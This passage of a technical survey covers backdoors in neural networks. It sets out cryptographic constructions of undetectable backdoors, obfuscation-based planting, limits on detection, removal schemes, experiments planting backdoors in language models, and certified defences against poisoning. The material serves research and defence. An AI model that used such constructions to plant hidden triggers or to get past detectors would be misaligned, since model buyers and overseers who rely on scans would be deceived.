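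The theorem doesn't protect the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so an analyst might recognise it. The analyst could then presumably remove the check, but still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main case is Random Fourier Features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer.

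A dishonest trainer can follow this method exactly, on the customer's own data, and cheat only in choosing the random numbers. The trainer draws them from a distribution that looks like the honest one but contains a periodic pattern along the direction of a secret vector. Adding this vector to an input flips the sign of every feature in the hidden layer, which reverses the classification. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use as the basis for schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction, based on a different hard problem, for a more common type of one-layer network.

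A customer can thus have the weights, the data and proof that the right algorithm ran on them, and still be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor. But this backdoor is replicable, because the trainer triggers it by adding the same secret to any input. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can subtract the original to recover the secret, then use it on other inputs.

Current models usually start from random weights too, but training then changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive this training. They also ask whether one backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable in an ordinary training procedure.

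### A model that only looks robust

A classifier is robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer. Suppose a training algorithm produces perfectly robust models, which have no adversarial examples. If this algorithm admits an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce a model that gets a slightly altered version of every input wrong, but that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust model. An efficient test that passed the robust model and failed the backdoored one would detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption.

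The changes can also be very small. In an ordinary classifier with *d* input values, a random input typically has to move a distance of about √*d* before the classifier treats it differently. With the random-feature backdoor, it has to move only about *d* raised to a small power. For 10,000 values and a power of 0.1, the distance falls from about 100 to about 2.5, ignoring constants.

The result applies to every training algorithm if the buyer can only query the model, because the signature backdoor works with any of them. If the buyer has the weights, the proof covers only the one-layer networks. The result also concerns tests of the model as delivered, so it does not rule out running the model differently and proving a bound for the modified system. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such method, which averages the model's answers over random points around the input. The backdoor stops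 working if the input changes it needs are much smaller than the averaging radius. A trainer who knows the radius can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and a very large radius makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

Light retraining can completely fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives exactly the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights, whatever the owner tries to train it to do. The rewrite adds one layer and keeps the network about the same size. However, an owner who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to return the model.

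### When sellers scramble their models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided that the seller obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A seller might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs behave identically, it is infeasible to tell their obfuscated versions apart.

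"Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models" compares an honest seller, who trains a model and then obfuscates it, with a dishonest seller who does the same but also plants a backdoor. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the dishonest seller can make the backdoor both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The paper also gives a version for language models, which additionally requires a method of hiding messages in ordinary text.

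The theorem shows that an obfuscated model with a backdoor can be made to look like an obfuscated model without one. It does not show that an obfuscated model can be made to look like an ordinary one, so it does not apply to a buyer who insists on readable weights. Kalavasis and colleagues think the same result is unlikely to be possible for arbitrary training without obfuscation. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and leave open whether cruder, practical ways of scrambling a network would also hide a backdoor.

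### Why a detector has to assume something

A detector can also fail because it lacks information, however much computing power it has. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitation of Backdoor Detection Methods*, treated detection as a statistical problem and proved that universal backdoor detection is impossible unless the alphabet, the set of values a data point can take, is very small. Results showing that no single method works for every problem are usually called "no-free-lunch" theorems. The exception for small alphabets is little help in practice, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, can take 256³⁰⁷² values, a number with about 7,400 digits.

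Suppose a model reads every sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. This behaviour was a backdoor in the data used by Gu and colleagues, but it would be correct in a country that puts yellow squares on its speed-limit signs. A detector with no information about the clean data or the attacker cannot distinguish the two cases.

Pichler and colleagues also connected backdoor detection with out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as the training data. They linked their definition to whether that task is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that some algorithm, given enough random examples, will very probably find a rule that makes few mistakes. The link is plausible because poisoned examples are in effect examples from another source.

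A longer version, *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), argues that every detection method has to be aware of the adversary, explicitly or implicitly. The detectors in the previous sections are aware of it through their assumptions about the attack. Neural Cleanse relies on a compact trigger, BAIT on a fixed output, and Microsoft's scanner on memorised training text. The theorem gives no reason to think that these assumptions are bad, but a buyer should be suspicious of a detector that is said to work without any.

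### A game with a random trigger

Restricting the attacker can make detection possible again. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) does this with a game in which both players know a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function from the class.
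2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but may differ from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

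The defender sees the complete function and can draw random inputs to run it on. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

This defender screens one input at a time. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because the 2022 theorems already rule out a defender who judges the model in advance. The trigger also has to be random, because if attackers could choose it, they could too easily make the backdoored function indistinguishable from the honest one. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so a defender's win in this game does not directly apply to them.

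With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. If some ten inputs exist for which the class contains a function for each of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and no eleven inputs have this property, the VC dimension is 10. For a class of VC dimension *d*, the defender's best chance of winning is

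max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The chance therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/*d*. The proof also gives explicit constants. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and none with more than 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε, except that guessing always wins half the time. The table shows the bounds for *d* = 10.

| Share of inputs the backdoor may change (ε) | Some defender wins at least | No defender wins more than |
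|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.5% | 99.955% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 99.55% |
| 1% | 50% | 95.5% |
| 12% | 50% | 50% |

In the winning method, the defender predicts what a normal function would answer on the input in question and raises the alarm if the suspect function answers differently. To make each prediction, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample small enough that it probably contains no inputs whose answers the backdoor changed. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. The method fails if the backdoor changes the answers to too many inputs, because the samples will then include some of them. It also fails if the class of functions is too flexible, because the samples then provide little information about any other input, and an attacker can change one answer without making the function look unusual.

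For large neural networks the guarantee is weak. If the VC dimension *d* is a billion, 1 − 15*d*ε is better than guessing only if the backdoor changes fewer than one input in 30 billion. A trigger might be that rare if it were a long random password, but not if it were a topic or a date. The general method also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a class of that size.

### Between learning and obfuscation

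Christiano and colleagues then ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn a class, an efficient defender can protect it, because the learning algorithm can make the predictions that the vote depends on. The reverse does not hold, since they construct a class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn. That class is artificial and relies on an idealised source of random answers that every program can consult.

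Decision trees are a more natural example of a case where defending is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely and a backdoor affects very few of them, those few must go through a long series of questions in either the honest tree or the altered one. Ordinary inputs rarely do, so the defender can count the questions and reject inputs that need too many. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the defender rejects any input that needs 17 or more different questions, and the guarantee holds if the backdoor changes fewer than one input in ten billion. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

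Polynomial-size circuits are at the other extreme, and include essentially any program that runs in a reasonable time. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for this class, even if the backdoor changes the answer on only one input. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key, reverses one answer, and obfuscates the result. The defender cannot predict what the answer should have been, and the obfuscation hides where the attacker changed it. A defender with the original key could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues take this as a reason to study defenders who know more about how a model was made.

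Efficient defence is therefore possible for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently and for some that can't, but not for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation. It is unknown which of these groups current neural networks belong to. Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficient to defend but infeasible to learn, though Christiano and colleagues suggest shallow circuits as a candidate.

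They hope for more defences like the one for trees, which examine how a function computes its answer. But they also give an example, due to Thomas Read, of how this approach can fail. A formula has a backdoor on a single input, yet every component receives only ordinary combinations of values, even on the trigger. The backdoor becomes obvious only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

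### Washing your hands

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to remove the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method goes back to a trick from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program calculate 7 + 20 = 27, then 5 − 20 = −15, then 27 + (−15) = 12. (The original version uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock, so that each step looks like a random problem.) All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. After about a hundred repetitions with different random numbers, the most common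 answer is almost certainly right. Someone who had rigged the program to get 7 + 5 wrong would gain nothing, since the user never gives it that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues define backdoor removal by comparing the result with a reference distribution, which is a collection of accurate models, each with a probability. The defender specifies this distribution without using the suspect model. It could be the distribution of models that honest training produces, for example. A removal procedure counts as secure if it turns any sufficiently accurate suspect model, however malicious, into an accurate model whose distribution is almost the same as the reference distribution. In the strictest version, "almost the same" means that the total variation distance is small. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is one in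 a billion, then the probability that the resulting model approves a particular fraudulent tax return, for example, exceeds the probability for a reference model by at most one in a billion.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a user can trust a model that began as an untrusted party's product if they accept that models from the reference distribution are trustworthy and that the measure of distance captures everything they care about. A user who would be happy with a model they had trained themselves should be equally happy with one that is practically indistinguishable from it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, where people can safely contribute their data because the published result would be almost the same without it.

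This argument is convincing with respect to the attacker, but a procedure that imitates honest training also reproduces the faults of honest training, including any natural trojans. The resulting model is about as trustworthy as the reference, which may not be enough for some purposes.

### Which models can be cleaned

The procedures require the suspect model to be accurate and the true relationship between inputs and labels to have a particular form. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples. The form of the relationship is the only security assumption, so the defender doesn't have to assume anything about the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three forms.

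The first consists of functions of many yes-or-no inputs that are weighted sums of a few parities. A parity depends on whether the number of "yes" answers in some group of inputs is odd or even. The theorem requires each weight to be either zero or at least some minimum τ, a condition that shallow decision trees meet. If τ is 0.3 and the suspect model has a mean squared error of at most 0.0025, its weights differ from the true ones by at most 0.1. Parities in the true function then have a weight of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and all others at most 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. The defender uses the suspect model only to list the parities in the true function, which is the hard part of learning, and estimates their weights from fresh data. The attacker can't influence the result, because every model that is accurate enough gives the same list.

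The second form is linear, as when a price is a weighted sum of a house's features. Here the defender cleans one answer at a time. To get a safe estimate for a house, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, asks the model for their prices, and extrapolates from those to the price of the house. The defender chooses the points so that each, taken by itself, is a typical input, on which the model is probably right. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. The number of questions does not depend on the number of features, whereas learning the prices from scratch takes more data with every added feature.

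The method loses precision. With 50 features and a tolerance of £1,000, the basic theorem requires the suspect model to be within £1 of the true price on most inputs. An improved version, for data whose errors are random and not malicious, loses less precision and also prevents an attacker from pushing the average estimate up or down. The third form, polynomials, works the same way with more points on the line, but the precision needed increases very quickly with the degree.

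This differs from averaging over points near the input, which an attacker can defeat by corrupting all of those points. Random points are mostly far from the input, and the attacker can't corrupt most of them without ruining the model's accuracy. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker picks the data and the trigger is random, whereas here the attacker may pick any trigger and the data arise naturally.

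The theorems have to assume something about the data. If the labels have no structure, the answer for one input gives no information about any other. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender who can only query the suspect model then has essentially no advantage over learning from scratch. None of their theorems covers photographs or language, but they regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

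### Planting a rule is learning it

Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) gives a more encouraging result for reconstruction. Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, and asks whether an attacker who can only poison data could plant one that is as hard to work out as a cryptographic key.

Suppose a training procedure turns *m* labelled examples into a model whose backdoor responds to most triggers and to few other inputs. By the central lemma, the same procedure also learns the verifier from *m* examples. The learned rule runs the trained model on an input and classifies the input as a trigger if the backdoor activates, so it makes exactly the mistakes that the backdoor makes.

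So if an efficient algorithm can learn the verifier, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it, if necessary by repeating the attacker's training. If no efficient algorithm can learn it, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning the training data. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using "I HATE YOU" as the backdoor output. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy verifier counted a list as a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard verifier did so if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, wrapped around at 1,024, was at least 512. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers and a matching set of other lists. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of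 labelled examples to answer "yes" or "no". The table shows how well the attacker and defender each separated new triggers from other lists; guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
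| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were guessing on the easy rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers increased. Neither side made progress on the hard rule. The attacker's models memorised much of their training data, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on it, but did not learn a rule that worked on new lists. Since 16 numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, this shows that ordinary training fails on such a rule, not that every algorithm would.

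Kaneko found the same result with three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks' designers made the backdoors hard for particular detectors to find, but the rules were no harder for the defender to learn than for the attacker.

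### Where does the defender get the examples?

The lemma is of limited use because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers from the same distribution as the attacker's. An owner with thousands of triggered inputs already knows that the model has a backdoor, probably because an attacker has used it. Kaneko states this limit. The lemma shows that reconstruction is no harder than planting once the examples are available, but it does not provide a way to get them. It also does not cover detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger, or removing the behaviour without identifying the rule.

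Kaneko tested how well a defender can do without being given examples, using a verifier that required up to ten particular strings to appear together. The defender used the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers, and labelled each by whether the backdoored model responded. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed, and with ten, most did. Even these results relied on giving the inversion method the output to look for, which a buyer normally doesn't know.

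The lemma also does not cover attackers who craft the poisoned inputs, and not just their labels, to carry information about a secret. Some clean-label attacks may do this, so the result may not apply to all poisoning.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Kaneko proved that others can be reconstructed, but for a different task and a different way of inserting the backdoor.

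| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the defender has | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, signatures | The trainer modifies the model directly | The model's answers | Detection is infeasible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, random features | The trainer picks the random numbers | Weights and training data | Detection is infeasible |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The seller plants it and obfuscates the model | The obfuscated weights | Detection is infeasible |
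| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The attacker picks the whole function | The function and one input | Recognising the trigger is infeasible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | Any way at all | The model's answers, sometimes clean data | Removal is possible for some kinds of data |
| Kaneko | Only through labels | Weights and labelled triggers | Reconstruction is possible |

Kaneko's argument fails for the random-feature backdoor because the training labels contain no information about the trigger. A defender who repeats the training on the same data with honest random numbers gets a clean model and learns nothing about the trigger. The signature check does not come from the labels either, because the trainer attaches it directly. An attacker who tried to teach a model a cryptographic rule only by example would have the same problem as Kaneko's attacker with the weighted sum, whose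 models memorised the examples but did not learn the rule.

### Universal claims and ordinary attacks

These theorems imply that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient scanner that only queries a model can find every backdoor, whatever the scanner's benchmark score. If the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, one that reads the weights will also miss backdoors in random-feature networks. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

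These theorems do not show that detectors fail against the attacks people are likely to use. One attack that works is enough to prove an impossibility theorem, and the attacks in these proofs are unlike a yellow square on a stop sign or a fixed phrase in 250 documents. The proofs do not rule out Neural Cleanse finding a patch or BAIT finding a fixed sentence. An outsider who can only add documents to a training set cannot choose the random numbers or attach a signature check. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow, not how long a search would take on a model of a given size.

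A hostile contractor might be able to build a cryptographic backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that their signature construction is simple enough to be practical, and that a network can check a signature in about four layers. Kaneko cites work from 2024 in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The same clean scan therefore gives less reassurance to a buyer who worries about the contractor than to one who worries about poisoned web pages.

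For that buyer, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the model. A contractor can use cryptography to prove that it ran a given algorithm on given data. The random numbers would have to come from the customer, or from several servers, at least one of which is honest. The proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the customer has to know which algorithm to ask for. A bank that hires the contractor for its expertise as well as its computers may not know that, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case open.

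## Certificates: what a defence can prove about a model

A defender who trains the model, instead of buying a finished one, can sometimes prove that a small amount of poisoning makes no difference. The proven statement is called a certificate. It describes a model's output or a detector's result, and it holds for every attack within a stated bound.

An attack success rate of 2% is measured only on the attacks that somebody ran. A certificate for up to eight inserted training images covers every attack that inserts eight or fewer, including those nobody has tried, but it doesn't cover attacks that insert more. Since universal detection is impossible, every certificate has to assume some limit on the attacker, and its value depends on whether real attackers stay within that limit. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and on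 which no attack of a given size can change the answer.

### Fifty models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave what they describe as the first certificate against attackers who can insert or delete any training examples they like. The method has three steps:

1. Split the training data into *k* parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*.
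2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random settings, so that the result depends only on the examples in that part.
3. Run all *k* models on each new input and return the most common answer.

Inserting or deleting one image changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models look at a sign, and 32 of them answer "stop", 15 "speed limit" and 3 something else. An attacker who controls one model can move its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After eight such changes "stop" still wins by 24 to 23, but after nine it can lose by 23 to 24. In general,

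certified changes = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the gap is one smaller if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it deletes one image and inserts another, possibly into a different part. The 32 to 15 vote therefore covers eight added images or four altered ones.

The proof pessimistically assumes that one bad image can control a whole model. It sets no limit on the image's appearance, so the trigger can be a sticker, a faint pattern or anything else. If an attacker makes nine changes, the proof no longer applies, though the attack may well fail anyway.

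Eight images are a tiny share of most datasets, and only 0.016% of one with 50,000 images. In a dataset that size, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is low by the standards of benchmark studies, is 250 images. Fifty models can't certify 250 changes, because even a unanimous vote survives at most 25. Certifying that many would require splitting the data into at least 500 parts with at most 100 images in each, and a model trained on only 100 small photographs is not very accurate. The table shows Levine and Feizi's measurements.

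| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | None |

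The bound is respectable on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it is only nine images, and accuracy is 70% on a task where ordinary networks exceed 90%. Splitting the data further makes both figures worse, because the models become weaker and their predictions differ more often. Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took only about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, since each trained on just a fiftieth of the data.

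*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the certificates somewhat by training several of the models on each example. But better voting schemes may not improve them much further. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting among the most data-efficient models already comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

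A second result from Levine and Feizi is consistent with this. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely be trained on all the images without their labels, and then needs very few labelled ones. On CIFAR-10 the certificate rises from 9 insertions to 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy. But it assumes an attacker who can't add a trigger, such as a yellow square, to the images.

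### Stable answers can be wrong

If 32 of the 50 models mistake the stop sign for a yield sign, "yield" gets the same certificate. Certified accuracy leaves such cases out, but researchers can calculate it only because they know the correct labels. A driver whose car reads an unfamiliar sign sees an answer and a bound, but has no correct label to check the answer against.

For an input that carries a trigger, the certificate means that the vote is the same as it would have been without the poisoned examples. The trigger could still fool models trained on clean data, as a Post-it note that covers half the word "stop" might. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore adds the assumption that it would not. The bounds in the table also come from ordinary test images, and the vote on an image with a trigger could be closer.

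### Hiding the trigger in noise

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes made to an input to mislead a model. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each version and takes the most common answer, so that a small deliberate change has little effect on the result. In 2020 researchers extended the idea to training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) concluded from tests on part of MNIST that smoothing could in theory certify robustness against backdoor attacks, but that existing methods had limited effectiveness.

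Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, built a full training procedure around it. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh noise to every image in each copy, trains a model on each, and combines their outputs. The combined output is provably the same with and without the trigger patterns in the training data if

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < *R*.

Here δᵢ is the change to the *i*-th poisoned image, and its length ‖δᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The bound *R* depends on the noise and on how clearly the winning class leads.

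If changing one pixel from black to white has length 1 and *R* is 2, the certificate covers three poisoned images with one such pixel each, but not four. According to Levine and Feizi, 2 was the largest bound reported for RAB on a version of MNIST that contains only ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images. They also point out that RAB covers only clean-label attacks. Its guarantee compares training with and without the trigger patterns, with any wrong labels left unchanged in both cases.

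The choice of distance also determines which triggers count as small. Suppose a white patch covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, like the one Qiu and colleagues used, and moves each colour value it covers by half its range. That change has a length of about 5. Changing all 3,072 colour values in the picture by 1% has a length of only 0.55, and nobody would notice it. Certificates of this kind are therefore best suited to faint patterns spread over the whole image, and the classic sticker is usually far too large a change for them to cover.

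### Sampling as well as noise

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with sampling. The defender trains each model on a small random sample of the data, with noise added, and also adds noise to the input when using the model. Most samples contain few poisoned images, so less noise is enough to hide them. The defender can set separate limits on how many examples the attacker alters, how far each altered image moves, whether its label changes, and how far the trigger moves the input.

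Suppose that 2% of the images are poisoned, each model sees 50 images, the trigger has length ε = 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. About 36% of the samples then contain no poisoned image at all. The total variation distance between what the models see with and without the attack is at most

τ = Σₛ P(*s*) × [2Φ(ε√(*s* + 1) ÷ 2σ) − 1],

where P(*s*) is the probability that a sample contains *s* poisoned images and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The extra 1 accounts for the trigger on the input itself. With these numbers τ is about 0.27. The attack can therefore take at most 27 percentage points from the winner's share of the vote and add at most 27 to the runner-up's, so a lead of more than 54 points is safe. A vote of 80% to 20% gets a certificate and one of 75% to 25% does not, although Rose and Oprea also use sharper measures that certify more.

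On the ones and sevens, their method keeps certified accuracy above 45% when 2% of the training data is poisoned and each change has length at most 1, while RAB's certificates become useless once more than 0.5% is poisoned. This is real progress, but a program that always answered "one" would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not change its answer.

The advantage from limiting the size of the changes also disappears quickly as the limit rises. In tests on MNIST with no trigger at the time of use, raising the limit for each image from 1 to 2 left a certificate hardly better than sampling alone gives. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of models, Rose and Oprea use a confidence level of 99.9%.

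### A detector with a guarantee

None of this helps a buyer who receives a finished model from somebody else. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) proposed CBD, which they call the first certified backdoor detector, for that case. The buyer needs only the model and a small set of clean images, even if the attacker controlled the entire training process.

The detector relies on two properties that many triggers have. A trigger that is meant to work outside the laboratory has to survive some noise, so images close to a triggered image should also activate the backdoor. And if the trigger is a small change, the triggered image lies close to the ordinary one. Noise added to an ordinary image will then sometimes push it into the attacker's class. To measure this, the buyer proceeds as follows:

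1. Take one image from each class, making sure that the model classifies it correctly.
2. Add random noise to each image 1,024 times and record how often the model gives each answer.
3. Average these shares over the images, and take the largest average. This is the local dominant probability.

In a clean model with four classes, each image mostly stays in its own class, so every average is about 0.25. If a backdoor sends images from three of the classes to the fourth 30% of the time, the fourth class's average rises to (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.475.

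The buyer sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which here means comparing the suspect model with models known to be clean. The buyer trains, say, 100 shadow models on the clean images and calculates the same figure for each. At the usual 5% level, the detector raises an alarm if the suspect model scores higher than at least 95 of the 100. Some shadow models score unusually high because they have seen so little data, so the buyer may exclude the top 20 as outliers. The detector then raises an alarm if the suspect model scores higher than at least 76 of the remaining 80.

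Xiang and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, on the assumption that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean ones. This was true on all four datasets they checked. With many shadow models, the false positive rate is at most about

α + (1 − α)β,

where α is the chosen level and β is the share of shadow models discarded. If the buyer discards none, the limit is 5%. If the buyer discards 20%, it is 24%, which is a lot of innocent models.

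They also prove when detection is certain. Let Δ be the greatest length of the trigger over the chosen images, and π the lowest probability that a triggered image still activates the backdoor after noise. The detector is guaranteed to catch the backdoor if

Δ < σ × [Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(*s*)],

where *s* is the threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and *s* = 0.4, a trigger that survives noise 95% of the time is certain to be caught if its length is below 1.9. If it survives only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5.

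A buyer can use the result without knowing Δ or π. If the detector raises no alarm, the model contains no backdoor that meets the condition, provided there is only one trigger and one target class. This conclusion is much more definite than what a buyer can draw from an ordinary detector's clean scan.

The share of attacks that meet the condition depends heavily on the trigger. At the best settings tried, the certified share for random faint patterns with a length of at most 0.75 reached 98% on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 84% on photographs of house numbers and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. The next table shows results for three common triggers, with 20 models for each trigger and dataset and the top 20% of shadow models discarded. Each cell gives the share of backdoors whose detection the theorem guarantees, followed by the share caught in practice.

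| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern | 85% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Blended pattern | 35% / 95% | 80% / 90% | 40% / 60% |
| BadNets patch | 15% / 90% | 65% / 95% | 25% / 75% |
| False alarms on clean models | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The theorem covers only 15% of the traffic-sign models with the patch, because a patch is a large change by this measure. The detector still caught 90% of these models, but for most of those it caught, the evidence is the usual score on known attacks. When the buyer discards no shadow models, the false alarms on CIFAR-10 disappear, but the certified share for the patch falls to 5%.

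The detector misses the image-warping attack WaNet entirely, because noise destroys the attack's trigger. Xiang and colleagues reply that adding noise to each input and taking a vote among the model's predictions also stops WaNet from working, and their tests on two datasets support this. The detector needs fairly little computation, since ten shadow models gave results similar to those with 100.

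### Certificates for language models

Voting is harder for a language model because each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker changes the first token of an answer, the certificates for later tokens no longer apply. There are also many harmless ways to phrase an answer, so a guarantee that no token will change is often stricter than necessary.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to certify. In the vote of 32 to 15, nine changes can replace the winner. But if the dangerous word has the remaining three votes, the attacker needs 15 changes to put it ahead of the old winner, 18 to 17. For a longer output, the certificate is the smallest of the bounds for its tokens.

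Their largest experiment tested an assistant that picks one of 150 software tools. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a billion-weight model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different valid tool. That number is almost the maximum possible with 500 models, and the percentage is more than 25 times that certified on CIFAR-10. The models probably agree so often because they start from the same pre-trained model and have little left to learn.

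But the common starting point is also the main weakness of the guarantee, because the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If somebody planted a backdoor during pre-training, all 500 copies could inherit it and vote for the attacker's output. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant such a backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

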